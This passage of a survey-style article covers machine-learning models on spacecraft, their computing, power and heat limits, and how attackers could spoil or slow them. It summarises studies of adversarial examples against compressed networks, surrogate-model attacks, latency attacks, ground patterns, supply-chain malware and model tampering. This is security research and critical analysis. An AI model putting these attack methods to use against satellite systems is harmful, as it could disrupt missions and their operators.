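# Onboard AI in spacecraft: how limits on computing and power open it to attack

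## Computing, power and time on a spacecraft

Onboard AI is the use of machine-learning models on a spacecraft's own computers instead of on the ground. Satellites use these models to discard cloudy photographs, find fires and floods, and choose where to point a camera next. Space agencies also want them for probes that travel too far from Earth for close supervision. A spacecraft's computer has to be small and light and use little power, its battery usually recharges only in sunlight, and its operators may reach it for only a few minutes a day. An attacker can exploit these limits by spoiling a model's results or by making each result take more time and energy.

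Most onboard AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through further layers until the last layer gives a result, such as "cloud" or "no cloud". The intermediate values are called activations. Developers find the weights by training: they run labelled examples through the network, compare its output with the correct labels and adjust the weights to reduce the error. One pass through the whole set of examples is a training epoch, and a network usually needs many. Each later use of the finished network on a new input is an inference. Training takes far more computing than inference, and in *Selected Trends in Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications*, Izzo, Meoni and colleagues (2022) knew of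 no mission that had trained a large model from start to finish on board. For now, spacecraft mostly run inference with models trained on Earth.

Engineers commonly shrink a network for use on a spacecraft in two ways. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits, for example 8 or 16 instead of 32. Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the result. The networks on CogniSAT-6, an Earth-observation satellite, have a fixed size of about 4 MB, which holds roughly one million weights at 32 bits each or four million at 8 bits. The radio link up to a satellite can limit a network's size as well as memory. For this reason, the European Space Agency (ESA) used 16-bit numbers when it held a public competition to train a network for its satellite OPS-SAT. Both methods can also change which errors a network makes.

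### Why models run on board

The graphics chips that dominate machine learning on Earth are poorly suited to spacecraft. Izzo and colleagues point out that they draw a lot of power, produce excess heat and usually lack protection against radiation. The main reason to run models onboard anyway is the limited radio link. A satellite in low Earth orbit can send data only while it passes over a ground station, which may add up to a few minutes a day, depending on its orbit and the number of stations.

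A small satellite can send little data to the ground during one contact. HYPSO-1, a university satellite that looks for algal blooms, has a downlink of 1 megabit per second, and ESA's OPS-SAT has one of 50. In five minutes of contact, HYPSO-1 can send about 38 MB and OPS-SAT just under 2 GB. Both are CubeSats, small satellites built from standard 10 cm cubes called "units"; a "6U" satellite has six. Fayyaz, Yang and El-Khatib (2026), in *Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats*, put the mass of one unit at under 1.33 kg.

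An onboard model can discard data before the satellite transmits it. In 2020, ESA's Φ-Sat-1 used a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, to identify cloudy pictures so that the satellite need not send them. *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) notes that rejecting a bad image afterwards saves storage and downlink, while detecting clouds before taking the picture also saves the time and energy of turning the spacecraft towards a useless target.

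Delay matters as well as volume, because a picture of a wildfire loses much of its value if it waits hours for the next ground station. Spacecraft around the Moon face the same limits over a longer link. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Readies Jetson Robotics Platforms For A Moon Mission* reports that Firefly Aerospace's first lunar lander sent back nearly 120 GB of images and video in 2025, which scientists are still working through. For its second mission, the company plans to put telescopes with a computer inside in lunar orbit, so that only the results need to be sent to Earth.

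### Three classes of onboard computer

Spacecraft engineers sum up the physical limits on a computer as SWaP (size, weight and power). Power is often the tightest limit on a small satellite, and Izzo and colleagues give a typical budget of a few watts. Radiation is a further constraint, because charged particles can flip a stored bit, crash a program or cause a current surge that destroys a component. Chips are classed largely by how they cope with these effects.

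Radiation-hardened flight processors use special circuits and duplicated parts to resist radiation, but this protection means that missions rely on chips that date back many years. The best-known, the RAD750, came out in 2001 and flies on the Perseverance rover and the James Webb Space Telescope. Glitchwire's *NASA's HPSC Processor Tests 500x Faster Than Current Spaceflight Computers* gives the RAD750's clock speed as 200 MHz and its performance as around 266 million instructions per second.

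NASA and the chip maker Microchip are developing a successor, the High Performance Spaceflight Computing processor (HPSC). Its designers aimed for up to 100 times the capacity of current flight computers. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) began testing it in February 2026, and JPL's *Hello Universe* (2026) reports early indications of 500 times the performance of the radiation-hardened chips now in use. That figure is a speed ratio from the developer's own unfinished tests and doesn't measure how much energy a task will use. NASA (2024) claims over 100 times the performance per watt of its current computers in a white paper on the design, and Mikaelian (2026) repeats the factor of 100 in a paper on lunar habitats. The chip also has more than 70 regions that software can switch off separately, and a control that slows a processor core to save power.

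Low-power AI accelerators use little energy because they do little besides the arithmetic of neural networks. Intel's Myriad 2 flew on Φ-Sat-1, and its successor, the Myriad X, flies on CogniSAT-6. In March 2026 the companies Syntiant and Novi Space announced that they had used ultra-low-power, quantised networks to detect objects in real time on a commercial satellite (SatNews, *Syntiant and Novi Space Successfully Demonstrate Low-Power AI Inference in Orbit*, 2026). TinyML, at the bottom end of this class, is machine learning on microcontrollers like those in household appliances. Most of the hardware in this class is commercial, with commercial tolerances. *Machine Learning in Space* (Lange, Fontana and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that the Myriad 2 withstands only half the total radiation dose of comparable hardened components.

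Commercial GPU modules offer the most speed and draw the most power. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, performs thousands of multiplications at once, and Nvidia's Jetson modules put one on a compact board. The Belgian firm EDGX (2026) launched two of its Nvidia-based STERNA computers on a SpaceX rideshare mission and gives their power draw as 10 to 45 watts, adjustable in flight. Later in 2026 the Indian start-up TakeMe2Space launched MOI-1A, a 6U satellite with a Jetson Orin NX module. Spider's Web's *Nvidia poleciała na orbitę. Nie wysyła gigabajtów zdjęć, tylko gotową odpowiedź* (2026) lists 117 TOPS (trillion operations per second), 16 GB of memory and a satellite mass of about 14 kg. That is far above the roughly 8 kg expected for six units at the 1.33 kg each that Fayyaz and colleagues quote. The same outlet describes YAM-9, on which JPL and Loft Orbital ran Google's Gemma 3 model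 to search images for types of place named in a text instruction. Clarence Oxford's *Sidus Space unveils FeatherEdge 248Vi computer for AI and ML* (2025) gives a higher speed, 248 TOPS, for a computer that Sidus Space planned to deliver from early 2026.

These figures are not directly comparable, because an "instruction" on a RAD750 and an "operation" in a TOPS rating are different units, and a TOPS rating is a peak that real networks seldom reach. Nearly all the numbers for GPU modules come from their makers. Lifetime is also uncertain. EDGX aims for seven years in orbit, while Lange and colleagues cite an estimate of at most two years in low Earth orbit for the Jetson Nano, an older and smaller module. The difference in power is still clear. At full draw, a STERNA computer uses roughly ten times what many small satellites have for everything on board, so a satellite carrying one needs larger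 solar panels or must keep it switched off most of the time.

### A deadline that the orbit sets

Some onboard models can run slowly, but the one on CogniSAT-6 must finish before the satellite passes over the ground being analysed. CogniSAT-6 is a 6U CubeSat that orbits the Earth at an altitude of 500 km. Since July 2025, JPL and the companies Ubotica and Open Cosmos have used it to test a technique called dynamic targeting, in which the satellite tilts its only camera forward, photographs the ground ahead, locates the clouds, and then turns the camera down to photograph a clear patch as it passes over.

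CogniSAT-6 covers about 7.5 km of ground each second. Tilting forward by 40, 45 or 50 degrees therefore gives it 60, 74 or 90 seconds before it passes over the place it has just imaged. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025), a plan written before the flight, describes the steps that must fit in that time. The camera takes the look-ahead image and passes it to the processor, which prepares and analyses it. Software turns the result into pointing commands, the satellite turns, and the camera takes a second image. Reading an image out of the camera normally took minutes, so the team had to read out less data.

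A convolutional network marks the cloudy pixels. The software then averages them into a cloud profile across the satellite's path, picks the clearest strip, and looks up the matching roll angle in a table that engineers computed on the ground. This analysis must finish within 6 seconds. The satellite starts to swing back while the analysis runs, but it cannot set its sideways roll until the analysis is done. In a run over the Democratic Republic of Congo on 1 August 2025, the turn took 60 to 70 of the 90 available seconds, and the satellite then needed time to settle.

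JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* reports that the first flight test took less than 90 seconds, without human involvement. The team had run eight such tests by the end of August 2025, so this is a demonstration and not yet a routine service. However, Japan's space agency already uses the same principle regularly to avoid clouds with an instrument on its GOSAT-2 satellite.

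Engineers who work on real-time systems have exact terms for such a schedule. The deadline *d* is the time by which a result must be ready. If the computation finishes at time *f*, its slack is

S = d − f

and a negative slack means that the result came too late. Its tardiness, the amount by which it is late, is the larger of zero and f − d. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, recommend that researchers report both, because an average running time can look healthy while individual results miss their deadlines. On CogniSAT-6 a late answer is worth nothing for that overflight, however accurate it is.

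### Energy and heat

Energy is power multiplied by time. A computer that draws 45 watts for ten minutes uses 7.5 watt-hours, and so does one that draws 10 watts for 45 minutes. A slow computation on a low-power chip can therefore drain a battery as much as a fast one on a high-power chip.

Most satellites in Earth orbit get their energy from solar panels and store some of it in a battery for the part of each orbit that lies in the Earth's shadow, the eclipse. At 500 km one orbit takes about 95 minutes, and simple geometry puts up to 36 of them in shadow. During the other 59 or so, the panels have to run the spacecraft and refill the battery. The energy balance adds this up over one orbit or one day:

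energy balance = energy generated − energy used

A satellite can use more energy than it generates over a single orbit because the battery covers the gap, but the battery runs down if the deficit continues. Operators therefore plan how long each device may run. The share of an orbit or day that a device is on is its duty cycle, and its average power is its power while on multiplied by the duty cycle. If a 45-watt computer runs for ten minutes of a 95-minute orbit, its duty cycle is about 10.5% and its average draw is 4.7 watts, assuming negligible standby draw. Operators base these plans on an expected running time, so a computation that overruns its ten minutes raises the duty cycle without any change to the hardware. How large an energy deficit an attacker can cause by prolonging computations depends on each mission's margins.

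Nearly all the electrical energy that a chip consumes turns into heat. On the ground, a fan blows it away. In a vacuum there is no air to carry it, so although conduction or pumped liquid can move heat through the structure, it can leave the spacecraft only as radiation from the outer surfaces. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface radiates in proportion to its area and to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The largest face of a typical 6U CubeSat, 20 by 30 cm, sheds about 25 watts at 27 °C if it radiates well. A 45-watt computer would need nearly two such faces to itself even if they absorbed no heat, but they also absorb sunlight, sunlight reflected by the Earth, and the Earth's own infrared radiation. Lange and colleagues give a range of −150 to +150 °C for surface temperatures in low orbit.

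Heat can stop a computation even when the battery is full. EDGX designed STERNA to draw less power when power or cooling runs short, which protects the hardware but slows each inference. Larger satellites must also get rid of heat. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia presented Kyber Galaxy, a 72-GPU system it designed with SpaceX for data centres in orbit. According to News' *Nvidia, SpaceX unveil AI computing system for orbital data centers* (2026), liquid loops will carry the heat to radiators that unfold in space. The system has not flown yet; CNBC has reported a launch in 2027.

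### Farther from Earth

A probe travelling between planets has no regular eclipses to plan for, but sunlight weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun. A solar panel at Mars receives a little under half the sunlight it would near Earth, and one at Jupiter receives about one twenty-seventh. Some probes carry a radioisotope generator, which turns the heat from radioactive decay into a small, steady supply of electricity.

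The larger difference is time, since a radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and the reply takes as long again. A probe also shares the Deep Space Network, NASA's set of large antennas, with other missions, and NASA gives the network's limited bandwidth as one reason for putting more computing on board. Beyond low orbit, spacecraft generally need radiation-hardened chips, which limits them to slower processors until NASA's High-Performance Spaceflight Computing (HPSC) processor flies.

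When something goes wrong, a spacecraft usually enters safe mode, in which it shuts down nonessential operations and waits for its operators to resolve the problem. A satellite in Earth orbit may wait hours for help, and a probe may wait longer. A lost hour is also more serious for a probe, which gets only one chance at an encounter with a moon or a comet, than for a satellite that photographs the same field every few days.

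### Attacks on results and attacks on cost

Security researchers distinguish attacks on a machine-learning system by what they damage. An integrity attack makes a model give a wrong output, for example by changing an image slightly so that a network mistakes cloud for clear sky. An availability attack makes a system too slow, too busy or too short of energy to serve its purpose. Gu and colleagues survey availability attacks that work by making a system do more computation. These attacks are a form of resource exhaustion and are called latency, energy-latency or sponge attacks.

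This kind of attack differs in two ways from the flood of requests that takes down a website. A single input of ordinary size can trigger an unusually large amount of computation, so a filter that counts requests or measures their size won't detect it. The attack can also leave the model's answer unchanged, so an operator who checks only whether the cloud maps are correct may not notice that the computer is running several times longer than planned.

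The usual measure of such an attack is the amplification factor. If *M* is some cost of processing an input, such as operations, seconds or joules, then

amplification factor = M(attacked input) ÷ median M(comparable normal inputs)

When an attacker has altered an existing image, researchers divide by the resources used to process the original image instead. The model, hardware and settings must stay the same, or the ratio will also reflect causes other than the attack. It also matters which resource *M* refers to. Ten times as many operations may not take ten times as long, because the chip may spend most of its time moving data in and out of memory.

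A large slowdown factor does not always cause harm. Suppose a cloud analysis normally takes 2 seconds and must finish within 6, the limit on CogniSAT-6. An image that doubles the running time cuts the slack from 4 seconds to 2, and the satellite still takes its picture. An image that quadruples it makes the result 2 seconds late, and the picture is lost. With a limit of 20 seconds, neither image would disrupt the schedule, though both would still use extra energy. Gu and colleagues therefore argue that the factor alone is not enough to determine whether a system will fail. Their cases come largely from self-driving cars and language models, so their definitions are a safer guide for spacecraft than their numbers.

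How much an attacker can increase a network's computing time or energy use depends partly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can calculate which change to an input increases time or energy use fastest. A grey-box attacker knows the network's design but not its exact weights. A black-box attacker knows neither, and has to practise on a similar model or learn from the system's responses. In some published attacks, it was enough to know how long the model took to produce each answer, without seeing the answers themselves.

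## Routes by which an attacker can reach an onboard model

An attacker who wants to mislead or slow down an onboard model first has to influence what the spacecraft computes. Ways of doing this range from laying a pattern on the ground, which needs no access to the spacecraft, to sending it commands. Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues (2023) collected more than 200 publicly reported satellite incidents in *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity*, and a revised version of their survey runs to 2026. Interference with radio links was the most common kind of incident, and loss of availability was the most common effect, but they know of no publicly confirmed incident in which an attack on a machine-learning model was the root cause. The case that attackers can reach onboard models by these routes therefore rests on experiments, simulations and argument.

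The table lists the routes roughly in order of the access an attacker needs. The last column is inferred from how such systems work, not from measurements.

| Route | What the attacker controls | Knowledge of the model needed | Resource at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene in view of a sensor | Objects or patterns on the ground | The model, or a similar one to practise on | Processor time and energy per image |
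| Radio signals | What a receiver on the satellite picks up | None for jamming, more for imitation signals | Processor time, propellant |
| Other payload users | Data or software on a shared computer | None to crowd the computer, some to craft slow inputs | Processor time, memory, storage |
| Training data and model files | What the model learns, or the model itself | Little for altered data; a stolen file reveals everything | Storage and the cost of every later inference |
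| Ground station | Uploads, downloads and contact times | Often available in the operator's files | Contact time |
| Command and data handling | Software, settings and schedules on board | None | Processor time, storage and energy of the whole spacecraft |

### The scene and the radio signals

An attacker can change the model's input by changing the ground that the camera photographs. Du, Law and colleagues (2021) call this a physical attack in *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*. A digital attack requires access to the image after the camera has taken it, for example in a memory buffer.

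In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested an attack outdoors. They calculated patterns of light and dark to confuse a car detector and laid them on the ground around a car, so that a driver could park inside the pattern. They also examined how lighting, weather and season affect the attack. The test aimed to make the detector give wrong results, not to make it do more computation.

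The pattern has to be large enough to show up in the satellite's images, and it works only when the satellite passes over. It won't slow down an ordinary network, which does the same arithmetic on every image of a given size. It can add work only if the amount of processing depends on what the image contains, as in software that checks each detected object in turn.

An attacker can also reach an onboard model from a distance by jamming radio signals, which drowns them out, or by spoofing them, which means imitating real ones. Some proposed models process radio signals directly, for example to choose a frequency free of interference, while others use data from navigation receivers. Peled and colleagues warn that false sensor data could make a satellite point in the wrong direction or carry out an unnecessary manoeuvre, which may use up irreplaceable propellant. A false alarm from a model that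 monitors the satellite's health could also put the satellite into safe mode. A jammer that keeps changing its frequency might force an anti-jamming model to make more decisions, but this would add little computation if the model already runs on a fixed schedule.

### Other users of the payload

The payload is the equipment that does a satellite's actual work, such as a camera or a communications relay. It often contains software from outside suppliers, and some satellites carry payloads for several customers. Peled and colleagues point out that the data connections between a satellite's subsystems are usually built for reliability and have few ways to check who sent a message. An attacker who controls one payload may therefore be able to reach other parts of the satellite. *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems* (Shigol, Peled and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier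 work that demonstrated an attack through a hosted payload, with ESA's OPS-SAT as the example.

A customer who can run software on a shared computer can take up the processor time or memory that another customer's model needs, without knowing anything about that model. A customer who can send inputs to a shared model can time its answers to look for inputs that take unusually long to process.

### Training data, model files and supplied parts

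Most onboard models are trained on the ground, so an attacker can reach them before launch. Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* that this makes white-box attacks easier, since an insider or an intruder in the developer's network can copy or alter a model without contacting the spacecraft. Models for the same task are often trained on similar datasets, so an input that fools one spacecraft's model may fool another's. Engineers who buy a finished component may not receive its source code, so they may be unable to inspect the model inside it.

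An attacker who tampers with a model before launch can exhaust the spacecraft's resources as well as spoil the model's results. Thummala and colleagues describe an attacker who adds unnecessary layers to a convolutional network and retrains it, so that it fills the spacecraft's storage and slows the system. Checking the file size would expose this attack, and the extra layers would not fit on CogniSAT-6, where networks have a fixed size of 4 MB.

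Future satellites may train a model together, each learning from its own data and passing on its changes to the model. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) warns that an attacker's changes could pass for legitimate ones that arrive late because a satellite was out of contact. Checking for malicious changes would use some of the satellites' limited computing power.

An attacker can also get in through supplied hardware. In *SpyChain*, Vanlyssel, Sobrados and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack in which an insider at a supplier hides malicious functions in a component's software before launch. They used NOS3, a NASA simulator that runs flight software with simulated satellite hardware. The flight software was NASA's core Flight System (cFS), an open-source framework that has flown on many missions. Programs in cFS exchange messages over a shared channel, where any program can read or send messages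 without proving its identity.

The team built five versions of the attack. Two used a single malicious program and three used a pair that worked together. Some versions started on a timer, and others started when navigation data showed that the satellite had reached orbit. In all five, the malicious software sent spacecraft data to an unauthorised receiver and could then crash on purpose, after which the flight software restarted. The crash would look like an ordinary software fault to an operator, and an attacker could repeat it to keep the satellite out of service.

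SpyChain did not involve a machine-learning model, but a restart of the flight software would also interrupt any model that depends on it. The simulator leaves out radiation, heat and changes in radio-link quality, and Vanlyssel and colleagues do not report how long an outage lasts or how much energy it uses. Their simulation is therefore evidence that a supplied component can disrupt a small satellite, but it can't be used to estimate how severe the disruption would be on a real one.

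### Ground stations and command access

Ground systems are often the easiest part of a satellite network to reach, because many connect to ordinary office networks and outside services. In 2022, attackers got into Viasat's KA-SAT network through remote-access equipment and disrupted tens of thousands of customer terminals. Many operators now rent time on commercial ground stations. Thummala and colleagues and *Satellite Intelligence* both describe this as an added risk, because more people can access the same equipment.

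An intruder at a ground station may be able to copy model files, alter data on its way to the satellite, or waste a pass over the station, which can delay a repair by hours. Controlling the station doesn't always let the intruder command the satellite, because a satellite that checks commands cryptographically will reject any sent without the right keys. But Peled and colleagues report that some satellites don't protect their command links adequately.

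The command and data handling subsystem (C&DH) receives commands, runs software and stores data. An attacker with access to it can delete or replace a model, or change when and how often it runs. Thummala and colleagues expect such an attacker to use these blunt methods instead of crafted inputs. They add that the attacker could overload the computer by raising the number of epochs in an onboard training run. An attacker with this much control could usually switch the payload off, so the main reason to overload the computer instead would be that it looks like a fault.

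### A taxonomy and two simulated attacks

Thummala and colleagues also offer a taxonomy of what makes a spacecraft's models vulnerable. It separates predictive models, which classify or forecast, from generative ones, which produce new data, and then considers six parameters:

- the mission's objectives and circumstances
- resource constraints
- how, where and when the model learns
- how the spacecraft stores models and data
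- whether an attacker can gain access to C&DH
- how much outsiders can learn about the model or interact with it

The paper argues that because a spacecraft has limited resources, repeated and unnecessary computation could drain its power, and inputs that take a lot of computing could slow its responses. Small models may also make errors that a larger one would avoid, as in the paper's example of a spacecraft dodging debris. Limited resources also make defence harder. A spacecraft has little computing power to spare for detecting intruders, its operators may not receive enough data to notice tampering quickly, and retraining a flawed model takes a lot of work. The paper supports these points with reasoning and examples, not measurements.

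Its two experiments instead tested whether tampering makes a model's results worse. Both used cFS with OnAIR, a NASA platform for trying out AI programs in simulated flight software.

One experiment imitated an attacker who breaks into the ground system and uploads an altered model. The team took sensor data from a suborbital flight of Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket and trained a simple model to predict one component of the rocket's change in velocity. Training used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters θ in repeated steps:

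θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇J

Here *J* measures the prediction error, ∇*J* is its gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If η is too large, each step overshoots and the error can grow. The malware raised η to between 0.5 and 0.9 and retrained the model. The mean squared error rose from close to zero at a learning rate of 0.001 to between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 8.8 × 10²⁵.

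An error that large means training failed completely, and a basic range check on the model's predictions would catch it. The untampered program had already reached an error of about 3 × 10²² at a learning rate of 0.05, so the result mostly confirms a well-known weakness of the training method. Thummala and colleagues call the result a total compromise of navigation, but they report only prediction errors, not the path of a vehicle that relied on the predictions.

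The other experiment used video from the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. An image classifier trained to recognise craters stood in for the rover's landing system, and malware added noise to each frame before the classifier received it. The malware replaced each pixel's brightness *x* with a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean *x*. This typically changed the brightness by about √*x*, or 10 for a pixel with brightness 100. The classifier identified craters in the original frames with more than 50% confidence but could not find them in the noisy ones. To do this on a real spacecraft, an attacker would need malicious software running between the camera and the model.

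The two experiments support the claim that an attacker already inside the system can spoil a model's results. Neither measured running time, energy use or loss of service, so they provide no evidence about resource exhaustion.

### A risk ranking built on estimates

Shigol and colleagues compared several types of attack in a risk assessment they presented at the SpaceSec workshop in February 2026. They adapted FRAME, a general scoring method that Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) had tested on six applications, including an email security system. In FRAME, a system's owner answers questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, about how easily an attacker could reach the model and how much harm each kind of attack would do. A list prepared with expert help links each attack to the conditions it needs. The method combines this information with success rates from published experiments to calculate a risk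 score for each attack.

For satellites, Shigol and colleagues added weights for how feasible an attack is, with higher numbers for easier targets:

| Property | Weights |
|---|---|
| Where the model runs | User equipment 1.0; ground system 0.7; payload 0.4; core systems of the satellite 0.1 |
| Orbit | Low 1.0; medium 0.8; geostationary 0.7 |
| Owner | Private or research 0.8; commercial 0.5; government 0.2 |

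They applied the method to five designs from published research: avoiding jamming in low orbit, shaping radio beams from a geostationary satellite, allocating frequencies, detecting abnormal radio traffic, and detecting faults in a satellite's health data. Integrity attacks ranked highest overall. Tampering with training and using misleading inputs were both among the five highest-scoring attacks for every design. For the beam-shaping model, the average risk score was 9.03 for integrity, 8.73 for privacy and 8.64 for availability.

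Attacks on computing resources and response time appeared in three of the five cases: jamming avoidance, beam shaping and traffic monitoring. The traffic monitor runs in a control centre on the ground, so only the other two involve the limits of a spacecraft's computer. Shigol and colleagues conclude that systems that must respond in real time are more exposed to these attacks than systems that process data in batches.

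The weights are estimates, and Shigol and colleagues describe them as a basis for relative comparison, not as measured probabilities. Weights of 0.4 and 0.1 are a reasonable way to record a judgement that a payload is easier to reach than a satellite's core systems, but they aren't evidence that it is four times easier. A gap as small as that between 8.73 and 8.64 means little.

Integrity attacks still ranked highest when the team changed the weights, but both examples in the paper change only the orbit weights. All attacks on a given satellite share the same orbit, so a new orbit weight could raise or lower their scores together without changing their order. The stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right. The paper is also inconsistent about where the frequency-allocation model is located. The text places it on the satellite, where the weight is 0.4, while the heatmap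 labels it as ground-based, which would make the weight 0.7.

The ranking may also reflect that researchers have published far more on fooling models than on slowing them down, so the success rates for latency attacks probably rest on fewer experiments. It also depends on the owner's answers to FRAME's questions, one of which is how serious it would be if certain inputs made the model use more resources. The operator of a small satellite with little spare battery capacity could reasonably rate this much higher than the operator of a large one. Shigol and colleagues want future work to calibrate the weights with expert surveys and to test defences on real hardware.

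## Small, fast models and the errors they allow

Engineers who shrink a network for a spacecraft usually check that it still does well on ordinary images. That check doesn't show how the network performs on images chosen by an attacker, and compression can change performance on the two kinds of image by very different amounts. Published experiments have given conflicting results on whether compressed networks are easier to fool, partly because some attacks fail on them for reasons that a better attack can overcome.

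### How designers buy speed

Besides removing weights and storing numbers in fewer bits, designers can shrink a network's input. Halving an image's width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels and cuts the multiplications in a convolutional network to about a quarter, but small objects may disappear. Using only some of a camera's colour bands also reduces computation.

Some designers also have to use a small training set, because few labelled images exist for a new camera before launch. Training on fewer images takes less computation, but the finished network runs no faster and is more likely to fail on unfamiliar scenes. Another option is a first-stage filter, a small model that checks every image and selects which ones to process further or send to the ground. Its mistakes can be permanent, because nobody can review an image that the satellite has deleted.

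Making a model faster can reduce its accuracy only slightly. In *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction*, Goudemant, Francesconi and colleagues (2026) built a detector that compares images taken before and after a disaster and marks damaged buildings. They ran it on a Jetson AGX Orin, an Nvidia GPU module that they limited to 30 watts. Switching to 8-bit numbers cut the time per image by about 13%. It lowered mean average precision, a score that rewards finding every building and raising few false alarms, by only 0.31 percentage points from about 56.6%. The test compared two versions of one network, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a much smaller network would lose.

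*First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) makes the stronger claim that compressing a large general-purpose model of satellite imagery to fit on a satellite did not reduce its performance. The in-orbit test used scenes that the team had selected and uploaded, so it measured ordinary accuracy, not resistance to attack.

A low-power chip can also prevent a designer from adding a protection they want. When a satellite's estimate of where its camera is pointing is wrong, its new image doesn't line up with the old one. Goudemant and colleagues simulated this by shifting the new images by 400 pixels. The score of their basic detector fell from 56.6% to 26.6%, while a version with a module that estimates and corrects the shift fell only from 57.8% to 49.4%.

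The correction module runs on the Jetson but not on the other board tested, AMD's Versal VCK190, whose AI accelerator supports only a fixed set of operations. A substitute built from operations the accelerator supports scored 29.2% on the shifted images. On aligned images, it came within about one point of the full version, so an ordinary test would barely reveal the missing protection. The shifts imitated pointing errors, not an attack, but the results show that a design can lose robustness with little change in its accuracy on aligned images.

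### Are compressed models easier to fool?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is one of the simplest ways to make one:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here *x* is the image and ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient of the network's error *L*, taken with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. The attacker changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps and usually increases the error more.

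Quantisation interferes with this calculation. Rounding turns a network's smooth response into a staircase, and on the flat part of a step the gradient is zero, so the attacker can't use it to work out how to change the input. Researchers call this gradient masking. The network may still make errors on nearby inputs, which the attacker could find by another method.

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested ten attacks on three small image networks, each in 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions. The table gives results for a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

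| Attack | 32-bit accuracy | 16-bit accuracy | 8-bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| ZOO, which estimates the gradient from the network's scores | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% |
| Square Attack, which tries random squares of small changes | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% |
| Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final answers | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| DeepFool, with images made to fool the 32-bit version | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |

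Gradient masking accounts for part of the 8-bit network's apparently much greater robustness to three of the four attacks. The network kept 82.3% accuracy when Costa and Pinto ran the Square Attack on it directly, but only 29.9% on images made by attacking the 32-bit version. Some of the gain seems real. The Boundary Attack fooled all three versions, but it had to change the images about seven times as much for the 8-bit network as for the 32-bit one. Costa and Pinto conclude that rounding erases small changes and can amplify larger ones.

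Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, got around the masking by attacking a copy of the network. They put 50,000 images through an 8-bit network, recorded only its answers and trained an ordinary network to imitate it. The copy agreed with the original on 82 to 84% of images. They then used PGD on the copy to alter images, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, and tested the altered images on the original. The original's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0%. The 32-bit version's accuracy fell almost as far, from 84.8% to 40.2%.

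The two nearly equal drops don't support Huckelberry and colleagues' view that this weakness is specific to quantised hardware. Their attack bypasses the masking that had protected the 8-bit network and leaves it about as vulnerable as the 32-bit one. The attack was much weaker on a network that detects whether a person is in the picture, whose accuracy stayed above 73% in both formats.

The method assumes that the attacker can feed images into the device in place of the camera's signal. For a satellite, this would probably mean getting access to the hardware before launch or obtaining a duplicate. Collecting the device's answers would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the microcontroller.

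Another way to avoid the masking is to simulate the rounding in a form that still has usable gradients. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) did this for networks that interpret brain signals. It attacked a full-precision network, a version with half its weights pruned and two 8-bit versions. Under the same PGD attack, all four were right 22 to 24% of the time. The simulated 8-bit network agreed with one running on real 8-bit software in 95 to 98% of cases, so the simulation is unlikely to explain the result. Brain signals differ greatly from satellite images, but the attacker in this test had equally good information about every version.

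Pruning individual weights, as Rehman and Shafique did, leaves the network's shape intact. Removing whole neurons saves more time on ordinary chips, as does replacing a large table of weights with a product of smaller ones (a low-rank approximation). Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that networks suited to these kinds of compression are easier to fool.

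Their reasoning starts from a single layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights *W*. The matrix stretches the input by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The overall size of the matrix is its Frobenius norm:

‖W‖F = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Compressible networks concentrate their weight in a few directions, so an attacker who changes the image along one of them gets a larger effect. If a layer's weight matrix *W* has *k* equal nonzero singular values, each one is ‖*W*‖F/√*k*. A matrix of norm 1 that acts equally in 100 directions therefore stretches each by 0.1, while one that acts equally in only four stretches each by 0.5, which is five times as much. Over many layers, these effects can multiply.

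Barsbey and colleagues derive upper limits on a network's sensitivity from this idea. Their experiments on several datasets and types of network found the predicted weakness, which the upper limits alone don't prove. The weakness persisted even when they trained the networks on adversarial examples, a standard defence. It comes from how the weights are distributed after training, since removing the small singular values leaves the large ones unchanged. Barsbey and colleagues also cite earlier work in which moderate pruning improved robustness and heavy pruning damaged it.

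These experiments give little reason to expect that using 8-bit numbers will either protect a network from a capable attacker or make the network much easier to fool. The case against heavy structural compression is stronger. None of the four studies of attacks on compressed networks used a spacecraft computer, so engineers would have to repeat the tests on their own network and chip.

### Making a clear scene look cloudy

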